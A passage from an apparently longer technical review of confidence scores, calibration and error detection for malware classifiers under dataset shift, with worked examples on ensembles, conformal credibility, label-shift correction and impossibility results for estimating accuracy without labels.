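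Finding $T$ takes a fraction of a second, and using it adds one division per logit. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy of the 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points. But Guo and colleagues assume that the validation files and the later files come from the same distribution. If the distribution has changed, a temperature fitted to last year's files may not suit this year's.

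### Methods that average several networks

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run each file through the network several times and average the probabilities. Every run uses a different random selection, so the runs can give different results. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, interpret this as approximate Bayesian inference, which considers many possible networks and weights them by how well they fit the training data. Li and colleagues used a dropout rate of 40% and ten runs per Android app. The method requires only one trained network, but with ten runs each verdict takes ten times as much computation.

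Variational Bayesian inference gives each weight in the network a bell curve, with its own mean and spread, instead of a single value. Developers begin with a prior, $p(w)$, which describes how plausible different weights are before the network has any data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data $D$ into a posterior, $p(w|D) \propto p(w)\,p(D|w)$. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a realistic network, so training adjusts the bell curves to approximate it as closely as possible. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, which does this with the same kind of gradient updates that train ordinary networks. To classify a file, the program repeatedly draws a complete set of weights from the curves and runs the network, then averages the results.

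Using a distribution for each weight doubles the number of values to learn, since each weight needs a mean and a spread (*BBQ-Networks*, 2016). The method is also harder to get right, because the quality of its uncertainty estimates depends on the prior and on how close the approximation is. A prior chosen for convenience can give unreasonable results. In one of their four detectors, Li and colleagues applied the method only to the final layer because it works poorly with that type of network.

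Those difficulties led Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, to propose a simpler alternative. They train $M$ separate networks, by default five, and average their probabilities:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y|x)$$

The networks in an ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the random order of their training data. An older practice trains each network on its own random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and this made the results worse in experiments. Each network can also be trained on copies of the examples that have been slightly altered to increase its error. An ensemble of five needs about five times as much computation and storage as one network, although the networks can be trained in parallel. Li and colleagues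 used ten networks, and also tried making some count more than others.

### Lack of data and noise

A detector's prediction for a file can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is noise, which causes data (aleatoric) uncertainty. For example, administrators and criminals may use the same remote-control program, so files with identical features carry different labels. More training files of this kind would not reduce this uncertainty. The second is a lack of relevant training data, which causes model (epistemic) uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates it with a model that learns a sine curve from points between −π and π. Outside that range, the model's predictions go wrong and its uncertainty rises. New malware families should mostly raise model uncertainty, and more labelled examples would lower it.

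A single network's probability can't separate uncertainty due to an ambiguous file from uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge, but an ensemble's predictions can. Suppose four networks each give one file a 50% probability of being malware, while for another file two networks give 99% and two give 1%. The average is 50% for both files, with an entropy of 1 bit. The entropies of the four separate predictions also average 1 bit for the first file, but only 0.08 bits for the second, because each network's prediction is nearly certain. Subtracting the average entropy from the entropy of the average gives 0 bits for the first file and 0.92 for the second. This difference, called knowledge uncertainty, is the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the networks. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (Yumlembam, Issac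 and Jacob, 2025) uses it along with the two entropies to decide which verdicts to accept.

Disagreement is only an indirect sign of missing data. Networks with the same design and training files may all make the same errors when they extrapolate, so their disagreement stays near zero even for a file unlike anything they were trained on. Measuring disagreement may also add little to ordinary predictive entropy in practice. Li and colleagues measured disagreement in two other ways, found that both closely followed predictive entropy, and reported only the entropy.

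### Scores that compare a file with known files

Security researchers have developed other scores that compare a new file with labelled examples. Herzog and colleagues tested three of these alongside the ordinary probabilities.

CADE, a system from 2021, trains a network to turn each file into a short list of coordinates, so that files of the same class end up close together and files of different classes far apart. It then measures how far a new file lies from the centre of a class. Some classes are more spread out than others, so CADE subtracts the class's median distance and divides by the median absolute deviation, the typical amount by which distances within the class differ from that median. If known malicious files lie at a median distance of 2.0 from their centre, with a median absolute deviation of 0.5, a new file at distance 4.0 scores $(4.0-2.0)/0.5 = 4$. CADE repeats the calculation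 for every class and keeps the smallest result.

A high score means that the file resembles no known class, not that the classifier is likely to be wrong about it. New malware that falls near the centre of the benign class gets a low score and seems safe. Herzog and colleagues found that errors on recent Android data were concentrated among the files with low scores.

Chen, Ding and Wagner introduced the contrastive pseudo-loss in 2023 as part of HCC, one of the detectors that Chow and colleagues tested. HCC's training adds a penalty when two files of the same class lie far apart, or when two files of different classes lie closer than a fixed margin. A new file's true label is unknown, so HCC computes the penalty from the predicted label instead (hence "pseudo"). It finds the file's nearest neighbours among the labelled training files and averages the penalties for pairing the file with each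 neighbour. If the detector labels a file benign but many of its neighbours are malicious, the pseudo-loss is high and the verdict counts as uncertain. Every verdict requires a search through the stored training files. Herzog and colleagues compared each file with 1,023 neighbours.

Transcend and its successor, Barbero and colleagues' Transcendent, use conformal credibility. The developers set aside some labelled files for calibration and choose a nonconformity measure, which measures how badly a file fits a class, such as one minus the probability that the detector assigns to that class. Suppose the detector calls a new file malicious with a probability of 70%, so its nonconformity is 0.30. If 6 of 200 malicious calibration files have a nonconformity of 0.30 or more, the file's credibility is 6/200, or 3%. Both systems withhold the verdict if credibility falls below a threshold for the predicted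 class. Transcendent uses labelled files to set the thresholds, aiming for the highest F1 among the accepted verdicts while rejecting fewer than 15% of all verdicts.

Credibility is a p-value, not the probability that the verdict is correct. If the new file came from the same distribution as the malicious calibration files, it would get a credibility of 3% or less about 3% of the time. A detector can label malware benign with high credibility if the malware looks like an ordinary benign file.

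The result also depends heavily on the nonconformity measure. If the measure is computed from a single network's probability, credibility cannot change the order of files within a predicted class, because a lower probability never leads to a higher credibility. It can only change how files predicted benign rank against files predicted malicious. Yumlembam and colleagues therefore use the entropies of an ensemble instead. Files set aside for calibration also can't be used for training. A cross-conformal version avoids this loss by training several models, each with a different part of the data held back, and taking the median of their p-values.

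### Ten predictions

The measures of calibration and ranking are easier to follow on a small example. A detector has classified ten files, listed here from the most to the least confident verdict:

| File | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Verdict | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | wrong |

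Eight of the ten verdicts are right, so the accuracy is 0.8. The wrong verdict on file 4 is a silent failure, because a rule that sends verdicts with confidence below 0.9 to an analyst would let it through. For comparison, a second score ignores the files and assigns every verdict 0.8, the overall accuracy.

### Measures of calibration

Negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\ln p_i$ over all files, where $p_i$ is the probability that the detector gave to the true label of file $i$. Lower is better. For a correct verdict, $p_i$ is the confidence, and for a wrong one it is one minus the confidence. File 1 adds 0.01 to the sum. File 4, whose true label had a probability of 5%, adds 3.0, which is more than the other nine files combined. The average over the ten files is 0.507. Most networks minimise negative log-likelihood in training.

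The Brier score averages $(1-p_i)^2$ instead, so no file can contribute more than 1. It is 0.146 for the ten files. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend training with proper scoring rules like these, under which a forecaster gets the best result on average by giving the true probabilities. Neither score measures calibration alone, though, because a more accurate detector also tends to score better.

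Expected calibration error isolates calibration. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition that, of all verdicts with confidence $c$, a share $c$ is correct. Among 100 verdicts with confidence 0.8, for example, 80 should be right. Few verdicts have exactly the same confidence, so the calculation sorts them into ranges, or bins, and compares accuracy with average confidence in each:

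$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$. Suppose there are two bins, one for confidence up to 0.75 and one for confidence above it. The lower bin has three files, with an average confidence of 0.650 and an accuracy of 0.667. The upper bin has seven, with an average confidence of 0.919 and an accuracy of 0.857. The error is $0.3 \times 0.017 + 0.7 \times 0.061$, or about 0.05. With five bins of equal width it would be 0.25, because some bins would hold a single file. With so few verdicts, the measure depends mainly on the choice of bins.

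The constant score of 0.8 has an expected calibration error of zero, because all ten verdicts fall into one bin where confidence and accuracy are both 0.8. Its negative log-likelihood, 0.500, is slightly better than the detector's because it avoids the large penalty for file 4. But it doesn't help an analyst tell which two verdicts are wrong. Herzog and colleagues use this kind of example to explain why they don't judge scores by calibration.

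Expected calibration error can also be low despite a serious problem when one class is rare. Li and colleagues apply the formula to the probability of malware, comparing it with the share of malicious files in each bin. Suppose a detector gives 9,800 files a 1% probability of malware, and 1% of them are malicious. It flags another 200 files with a probability of 90%, so about 10% of these alarms should be false, but half are. The gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of malicious files is zero in the large bin and 0.4 in the small one. Because the small bin holds only 2% of the files, the expected calibration error is just 0.008.

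To fix this, they count every bin equally, which gives 0.2 here, but a bin with a handful of files then matters as much as one with thousands. For the other two measures, they average over benign and malicious files separately and then take the mean of the two results. This can change the score substantially. On test data without any deliberate shift, one of their uncorrected detectors had a negative log-likelihood of 0.100 by the usual formula and 0.329 by the balanced one.

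### Measures of ranking

An operator can keep only the most confident verdicts and send the rest to analysts. Coverage is the share of verdicts kept, and risk is the share of kept verdicts that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots risk at every level of coverage. In the example, risk is zero when the operator keeps up to three verdicts. It rises to 25% at four because the verdict on file 4 is wrong, then falls to 11% at nine and ends at 20% when the operator keeps every verdict.

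The average risk over all ten points is the area under the curve, 0.120. Even a perfect score would not bring this to zero, because at full coverage the operator has to keep the detector's two errors. The best possible order places both errors last. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the general formula for this ideal. For a classifier with overall accuracy $a$, accuracy is 1 up to a coverage of $a$, and $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The ideal area for the ten files is 0.031, so the excess area is 0.088. The constant score ties all verdicts, so the calculation averages over every possible order, which gives a risk of 20% at every coverage and an excess area of 0.169.

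Confident errors add a lot to this measure because they stay among the kept verdicts at almost every coverage. File 4 accounts for 0.110 of the total area of 0.120, and file 10 for the other 0.010. The excess area still depends on how many errors the classifier makes, so Herzog and colleagues read it together with F1. The ideal order may also be impossible to achieve, since some errors come from noise that no score could predict.

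Failure AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. The example has eight correct verdicts and two wrong ones (files 4 and 10), which makes 16 pairs. Three correct verdicts have higher confidence than file 4's verdict, and all eight have higher confidence than file 10's, so failure AUROC is 11/16, or 0.69. The constant score gets 0.5, the same as chance.

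Failure AUROC doesn't depend directly on the error rate, so it is suitable for tracking a score over months as the detector gets worse. But very different rankings can have the same failure AUROC. If the two errors were files 6 and 8, it would again be 11/16, although neither error would have a confidence above 0.85. The excess area would fall from 0.088 to 0.067.

The most practical measure is the share of errors an analyst finds when reviewing a fixed number of files. An analyst who can check two files would take files 9 and 10 and find one of the two errors, or 50%. Picking two files at random would find 20% of the errors on average. Unlike the excess area, this measure doesn't reflect how confident the classifier was in the errors the analyst misses.

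| Measure | Detector's confidence | 0.8 for every file |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.507 | 0.500 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.146 | 0.160 |
| Expected calibration error, two bins (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0 |
| Excess area (lower is better) | 0.088 | 0.169 |
| Failure AUROC (higher is better) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Errors found by checking two files | 50% | 20% |

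All six measures need true labels, so a company can calculate them only in retrospect. If dataset shift lowered accuracy to 0.6, the constant score would stay at 0.8, making it poorly calibrated as well as poor at ranking predictions.

### Why temperature scaling cannot find more errors in a binary classifier

In a two-class network, confidence depends only on the gap $\Delta$ between the larger and the smaller logit. With temperature $T$ it is

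$$s_T = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

For any positive temperature $T$, a larger gap gives a higher confidence, so changing $T$ does not change how files rank by confidence.

A temperature of 1.5 lowers the negative log-likelihood on the ten files from 0.507 to 0.480. The confidence for file 4 drops from 0.95 to 0.88, but the confidence for file 5, whose verdict is right, drops from 0.90 to 0.81 and stays below that of file 4. The excess area, failure AUROC and the share of errors found by checking two files do not change. Scaling does change how many files pass a fixed threshold, since five files had a confidence of at least 0.9 before scaling and only two have it afterwards. The operator could have got the same effect without scaling by raising the threshold to 0.97.

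Some other simple corrections can change the order of files ranked by confidence. Platt scaling, which Guo and colleagues also describe, multiplies the logit by one constant and adds another. The added constant raises the confidence of verdicts in one class and lowers it in the other, so files given different verdicts can swap places in the ranking.

With three or more classes, even temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of two inputs with logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). The first has the higher confidence at $T=1$ (0.576 against 0.512), but the second does at $T=3$ (0.428 against 0.411). This happens because a high temperature gives more weight to unlikely classes, and the first input has two classes close behind its top class while the second has one. They expect such swaps to be rare and to have little effect. Moving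 many errors to the bottom of the ranking requires information that the single network's logits don't contain, such as disagreement within an ensemble or the network's internal representation of the file.

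## What theory says confidence can reveal without labels

Estimating errors after deployment from confidence scores alone relies on the labelled training files, the unlabelled new files, and an assumption about how the two differ. The assumption matters most, because if any change is possible, two situations with very different error rates can produce exactly the same scores. If only the class proportions have changed, a company can correct the classifier's probabilities and estimate its current error rate without new labels.

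### When unlabelled files determine the error rate

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, exactly when a classifier's accuracy on new inputs can be determined without labels for them. Suppose a company has unlimited data, and so knows the training distribution $p_s(x,y)$ and the distribution of new inputs $p_t(x)$. The error rate on the new inputs also depends on $p_t(y|x)$, the probability of each label for a new file with features $x$, which the company can't observe. Accuracy is identifiable if only one value fits the available information. For an arbitrary classifier, this holds if and only if $p_s(x,y)$, $p_t(x)$ and the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible $p_t(y|x)$.

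One direction of the proof is simple. If only one $p_t(y|x)$ is possible, the company can calculate the error rate for every feature pattern and average over the new files. For the other direction, suppose two versions of $p_t(y|x)$, A and B, both fit the information. Take a classifier that answers "benign" wherever A gives malware a higher probability than B does, and "malicious" wherever A gives it a lower one. On every pattern where the versions differ, this classifier is wrong more often under A than under B. Its error rate therefore has two possible values, and the company can't tell which is correct by collecting more unlabelled files.

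The proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the disagreement, so a particular detector might happen to have the same error rate under both versions. A method meant to work for any detector can't rely on this.

Garg and colleagues give an example in which the inputs follow two bell curves, but they leave the numbers open. In the version used here, each file has a single feature $x$, centred at −1 for benign files and 1 for malicious files, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Half the training files are malicious. The detector flags every file with $x$ above 1, which gives it a recall of 50%, a false positive rate of 2.3% and an error rate of 26.1%.

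Later, the new inputs follow a mixture of the same two curves, with 90% of the weight on the curve centred at −1. If this is label shift, 10% of the new files are malicious. If it is covariate shift, the probability of malware at each $x$ is still $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, as in training, and only the distribution of inputs has moved to the left. At $x=0$, where half the training files were malicious, 10% of the new files are malicious under label shift and 50% under covariate shift.

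| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Files that are malicious | 10% | 28% |
| Files flagged | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Recall | 50% | 24% |
| Error rate | 7.0% | 21.6% |

The inputs have the same distribution in both columns, so every score computed from them does too. Average confidence, disagreement within an ensemble and distance from known files are identical, although the error rate is three times as high under covariate shift. A method that estimates accuracy correctly for one column must be wrong for the other, so no single method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift.

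Garg and colleagues state that every classifier has different error rates under label shift and covariate shift, but one term in their derivation has the wrong sign. A detector that flags every file with $x$ above 0 is a counterexample, with an error rate of 15.9% under both. Its performance is still ambiguous, because its recall is 84% under label shift and 62% under covariate shift.

### What covariate shift allows

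If $p(y|x)$ has not changed, a company can calculate the new error rate from its old labelled files. It gives each old file a weight that shows how much more common its features have become, then takes the weighted average of the errors:

$$\text{error}_t = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{verdict} \neq y\}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over the training distribution. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) credits Hidetoshi Shimodaira with proposing these importance weights in 2000 for retraining models.

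Suppose 80% of the old files are ordinary programs, which the detector misclassifies 1% of the time, and 20% are installers, which it misclassifies 10% of the time. The overall error rate is 2.8%. If installers later make up 60% of the files, each old installer gets a weight of $60/20 = 3$ and each ordinary program a weight of $40/80 = 0.5$. The new error rate is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 1\% + 3 \times 0.2 \times 10\% = 6.4\%$.

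The weighted average works only for patterns that occurred in training. If a tenth of the new files have patterns that never did, the average covers the other nine tenths, and the remaining files can add anywhere from 0 to 10 percentage points to the error rate. Patterns that were very rare in training are almost as bad. A pattern found in one old file in 10,000 and one new file in ten gets a weight of 1,000, so the estimate for a tenth of the new files depends on a few old ones. The company also has to estimate the weights, which is difficult with thousands of features.

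If a network's probabilities are right for every input pattern, they stay right under covariate shift. Its average confidence on the new files then equals its accuracy, so accuracy can be estimated without labels. Ordinary calibration is weaker, because it only requires the probabilities to be right on average across files given the same confidence. For example, a detector might be 90% confident about every installer and every game, but right about all the installers and only 80% of the games. It is perfectly calibrated on equal numbers of each. If the new files are all games, its confidence stays at 90% but its accuracy drops to 80%.

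Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires stated confidence to be right within many subgroups as well as overall. Rabanser and Papernot draw on a 2025 result by Gollakota and colleagues that links multicalibration to predicting a model's errors. A developer can train a second model to predict which verdicts are wrong, and if it predicts them better than the confidence score does, the detector isn't multicalibrated. This check uses old labelled files, so it can't cover a malware family that appears later.

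### What label shift allows

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, show how to correct a classifier's probabilities when only the class proportions have changed. Let $\pi_i$ be the proportion of class $i$ in training and $\pi'_i$ its new proportion. The corrected probability is

$$p'(i|x) = \frac{\dfrac{\pi'_i}{\pi_i}\,p(i|x)}{\sum_j \dfrac{\pi'_j}{\pi_j}\,p(j|x)}$$

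The correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of that class's new proportion to its old one, then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. For example, if 10% of the training files were malicious but only 1% of the new files are, and the detector gives a new file a 90% probability of malware, the value for malware becomes $0.90 \times 0.01/0.10 = 0.09$ and the value for benign becomes $0.10 \times 0.99/0.90 = 0.11$. The corrected probability of malware is $0.09/0.20$, or 45%.

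At a threshold of 50%, the verdict changes from malicious to benign, because the corrected probability reaches 50% only if the original was at least 91.7%. A company may still want an analyst to look at a file with a 45% chance of being malware, but it shouldn't expect nine in ten such alarms to be real. The correction lowers every file's logit by the same amount, about 2.4, so it can change how files rank by confidence, just as Platt scaling can.

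The new proportions are usually unknown. Lipton and colleagues estimate them from the confusion matrix, which lists how often the classifier gives each verdict for each true class. For a detector with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%,

$$\begin{pmatrix}\text{share flagged}\\ \text{share passed}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.95 & 0.01\\ 0.05 & 0.99\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\text{malicious share}\\ \text{benign share}\end{pmatrix}$$

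The company measures the left side on new files and solves for the right. With two classes, this is the correction formula from earlier, which turns a flagged share of 1.94% into a malicious share of 1%. The matrix extends the formula to detectors that distinguish many types of malware. Lipton and colleagues found a 1966 forerunner of the method in epidemiology, and added error bounds and tests on high-dimensional data.

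The method assumes that each class looks the same as it did in training, that every class that occurs in use also occurred in training, and that the matrix is invertible, which for two classes means that recall differs from the false positive rate. The detector doesn't need to be calibrated or even very accurate, but a poor one gives noisy estimates, because any error in the flagged share is divided by the difference between recall and the false positive rate. With a recall of 30% and a false positive rate of 20%, the error becomes ten times larger.

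With 10,000 new files, the estimate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points from chance alone. A small change in the benign files can cause a larger error. If the false positive rate has risen from 1% to 1.5% without the company's knowledge, the estimate becomes 1.5%, which is 50% higher than the true share.

Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the probabilities instead of the verdicts. It starts with the training proportions as its estimate, corrects each new file's probability to fit that estimate, and takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate. It repeats the last two steps until the estimate stops changing. Saerens and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a network trained on equal classes. When one class had shrunk to 10%, the repeated correction estimated its share at 14.7% on average, compared with 18.1%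 for the confusion matrix. The repeated correction also raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true proportions.

Lipton and colleagues motivate their method with a pneumonia detector trained on patients of whom 0.1% had the disease. One January, it suddenly flags 5% of patients. Label shift is plausible in this case because pneumonia looks much the same on an X-ray whether or not there is an outbreak. It is less plausible for malware because malware writers change how their programs look to avoid detection.

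### One alert rate, several explanations

Without the assumption of label shift, a company can't work out both the malicious share and recall from the number of alerts. The earlier example, in which the flagged share fell from 10.4% to 1.94%, had two explanations. Even if the false positive rate stays at 1%, many more fit:

| Malicious share | Recall | Missed malware per 10,000 files | Error rate |
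|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5 | 1.0% |
| 2% | 48% | 104 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 20% | 401 | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 896 | 9.9% |

Confidence scores carry more information than an alert count, but whether they can separate the top row from the bottom one depends on what the missed malware looks like. In the worst case, the features of new malware have the same distribution as those of benign files. Suppose 1% of the new files are familiar malware, 9% are new malware of this kind, and 90% are benign. The detector catches 95% of the familiar malware and flags 1% of the new malware by accident, so its recall is $(0.95 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 9)/10$, or 10.4%.

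These are the figures in the bottom row, but the inputs have the same distribution as in the top row, where 1% of files are familiar malware and 99% are benign. Every possible confidence score therefore has the same distribution in both rows. Garg and colleagues' theorem describes this situation, and better calibration, ensembles or distance measures cannot resolve it.

New malware will often differ from benign software in some feature. When it does, $p_t(x)$ changes, and a good score might show that unfamiliar files have arrived. The company still couldn't conclude that recall has dropped, because a popular new harmless program can also produce a large group of unfamiliar files.

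### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network eventually becomes highly confident as inputs move away from its training data. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

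Multiplying all the features of an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it across a limited number of region borders, after which it stays in one region, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, the differences between the logits change at a constant rate. Unless two classes have the same slope, the gap between one logit and all the others grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting direction.

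Suppose the gap between two logits is $0.5\alpha - 3$ in the last region. At $\alpha = 10$ the gap is 2 and the confidence is 88%, and at $\alpha = 20$ the confidence rises to 99.9%. A temperature of 2 halves the gap and lowers the confidence at $\alpha = 20$ to 97%, but at $\alpha = 40$ it is above 99.9% even with this temperature. Temperature scaling therefore only increases the $\alpha$ at which confidence approaches 100%, and a rule that withholds low-confidence verdicts will not withhold them for such inputs.

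Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying the pixel values of random-noise images by larger and larger factors until a network was 99.9% confident. Every image reached that level. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the median factor needed was 8.1.

In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each training example adds a bump to the class scores that fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every class has a score near zero, so the probabilities become nearly equal. Hein and colleagues calculate how far away an input has to be for this to happen.

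The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and an Android app described by ones and zeros can't move arbitrarily far from the training data. Packet counts in network traffic have no fixed limit, though developers often rescale them. The theorem also covers only single networks, and an ensemble can stay uncertain if its members disagree. New malware families also don't usually look like old files with every feature scaled up by the same factor.

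Results on ordinary unfamiliar images are more relevant and less extreme. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 95% on test photographs of the kinds it was trained on to 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. But a threshold that kept 95% of the test photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images, including the noise that made the network most confident. Average confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10 but show other objects, it stayed at 76%. Noise training helped least when the unfamiliar images resembled familiar ones. Malware detectors often face this harder case, because malware can share code with known programs or imitate them.

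### The gap between actual and ideal abstention

Rabanser and Papernot use the selective classification gap to measure how far a classifier's abstention falls short of the ideal. At a given coverage, the gap is the accuracy under the ideal ordering minus the accuracy under the classifier's own ordering. In the earlier example, keeping eight of the ten verdicts would ideally give 100% accuracy. Keeping the eight that the detector is most confident in gives 87.5%, because they include the error on file 4, so the gap is 12.5 percentage points.

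They attribute the gap to five sources:

- noise in the labels, which no classifier can predict
- a model too simple to learn the best rule
- confidence that puts verdicts in the wrong order
- chance variation in a finite test set
- practical problems, mainly incomplete training and dataset shift

The theorem bounds the gap by the sum of these terms, but the bound can fail under the printed definition of the term for model limits. For example, if every file has a 40% chance of being malicious and a detector flags them all, the gap at 40% coverage is 0.6, but the terms for noise, model limits and ranking add up to only 0.4.

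The contribution of ranking can be calculated exactly, without that term. Suppose a detector is always right about 80 clear files and right half the time about 20 ambiguous ones. Its accuracy is 90%, so the ideal accuracy when it keeps only 90 of its 100 verdicts is 100%. No score can identify in advance which ambiguous verdicts are wrong, so the best possible score keeps the 80 clear files and ten ambiguous ones, for an expected accuracy of 94.4%. A score that ranks at random gets 90%, which is 10 points below the ideal. Of those 10 points, 5.6 are unavoidable and 4.4 are due to poor ranking.

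The 4.4-point gap can shrink only if the confidence scores rank the inputs in a different order. In tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling left the gap largely unchanged, while ensembles of five networks reduced it the most.

For dataset shift, Rabanser and Papernot add a term that is at most the distance between the training and test distributions, measured by how differently a set of functions behaves on the two. This offers little help to a company without labels. If the distance compares only the inputs, it doesn't reflect changes in $p(y|x)$. In the example of malware that looks exactly like benign software, the distance would be the same whether recall was 95% or 10.4%. If the distance includes the labels, nobody can calculate it before they arrive. The distance is also only an upper limit on the term, so a large shift can leave the ranking intact.

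### What the impossibility results leave open

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, work out how many labels are needed to guard against every possible shift. A prediction set is a list of the labels a classifier considers plausible for an input. A malware detector can answer "malicious", "benign" or both, and answering "both" means it abstains. Han and colleagues require the set to contain the true label for a fixed share of each class, say 90% of malicious files and 90% of benign ones. A detector could meet this requirement by always answering "both", so the difficulty is keeping the sets small.

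Suppose that 9% of new files have an unfamiliar pattern and another 1% are malware of a familiar kind. If all the unfamiliar files are malicious, they make up nine tenths of the malware, so a detector must list "malicious" for at least eight ninths of them to cover 90% of all malware. The inputs would be identical if the unfamiliar files were all benign. Any rule that works without labels and reaches 90% coverage in the first case must therefore list "malicious" unnecessarily for at least 8% of all new files in the second, even with unlimited unlabelled files.

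Han and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or another assumption that links the old data to the new. The same is true of Garg and colleagues' theorem. Both results show that every method fails under some shift, but not how often such shifts occur. Garg and colleagues also proposed a method that estimates accuracy from the share of new inputs with confidence above a threshold, and it did well on many of the shifts they tried.

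Thresholds set from old labelled data have had mixed results under real shifts. Han and colleagues set them once for all classes together and once for each class separately, aiming for 90% coverage. When an image classifier moved from clip art to photographs, separate thresholds raised coverage of the worst class from 19% to 86%. When a system that recognises human actions moved to another dataset with different sensors, coverage of the worst class stayed near zero with either method. The old thresholds alone gave no advance indication of which outcome would follow.

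A confidence alarm for malware can work only if new malware lowers the detector's confidence whenever it raises the error rate, and ordinary changes in benign software leave confidence mostly unchanged. Whether these conditions hold depends on how software changes, not on the definition of a confidence score, so researchers have to test them on past shifts for which labels are now available.

### What a small labelled sample adds

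Fresh labels remove the ambiguity. Han and colleagues calculate how many a company needs before it can set a useful threshold for each class. For two classes, 90% coverage, and 95% certainty that both thresholds are valid, the minimum is 42 labelled files per class. With fewer, even a threshold set at the most extreme score in the sample might be too lenient, so the only safe option is to list that class for every file. At 42 the thresholds are still very cautious, and halving their error takes roughly four times as many labels. Malware is also rare. If 1% of files are malicious, a company would have to label about 4,200 random files to find 42 malicious ones.

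Estimating the overall malware share takes fewer labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a classifier's verdicts on many files with true labels for a few. The estimate is the share of all files that the detector flags, minus the share of labelled files that are false alarms, plus the share that are misses. The method assumes nothing about the detector's accuracy, but its basic form requires the labelled files to be a random sample of the current ones.

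Suppose a company flags 1.94% of 10,000 new files and labels another 1,000 chosen at random. If the detector is working properly and 1% of files are malicious, the sample should contain about ten false alarms and at most one miss, for an estimated error rate of about 1%, plus or minus 0.7 percentage points. If recall has fallen to 10.4% and 10% of files are malicious, the sample should contain about nine false alarms and 90 misses, for an estimated error rate of about 10%, plus or minus 1.9 points. The labeled sample can therefore distinguish two explanations that no confidence score could separate.

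Almost all of this comes from the labels. With 1% malware, the detector's verdicts don't narrow the margin of error, because false alarms are about as common as malware. The verdicts help when malware is common and the detector works well: with 10% malware and a recall of 95%, they cut the margin from 1.9 points to about 0.9.

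## Controlled tests on image and text classifiers

In a controlled test, researchers change the test inputs by a known amount, for example blurring photographs at five strengths, and keep the true labels. They can check whether confidence falls along with accuracy and whether the wrong verdicts get the lowest scores. In most such tests on images and text, confidence falls less than accuracy, so networks become more overconfident as the shift grows. The ranking of verdicts by confidence degrades less. Recent image classifiers have a failure AUROC of about 0.85 averaged over many shifts, but nearly all of those shifts are artificial.

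### Early results without shift

The early work used unshifted data. Guo and colleagues found calibration errors of 4 to 10 percentage points for most image and text classifiers. Temperature scaling brought the error below 3 points in 18 of their 19 cases.

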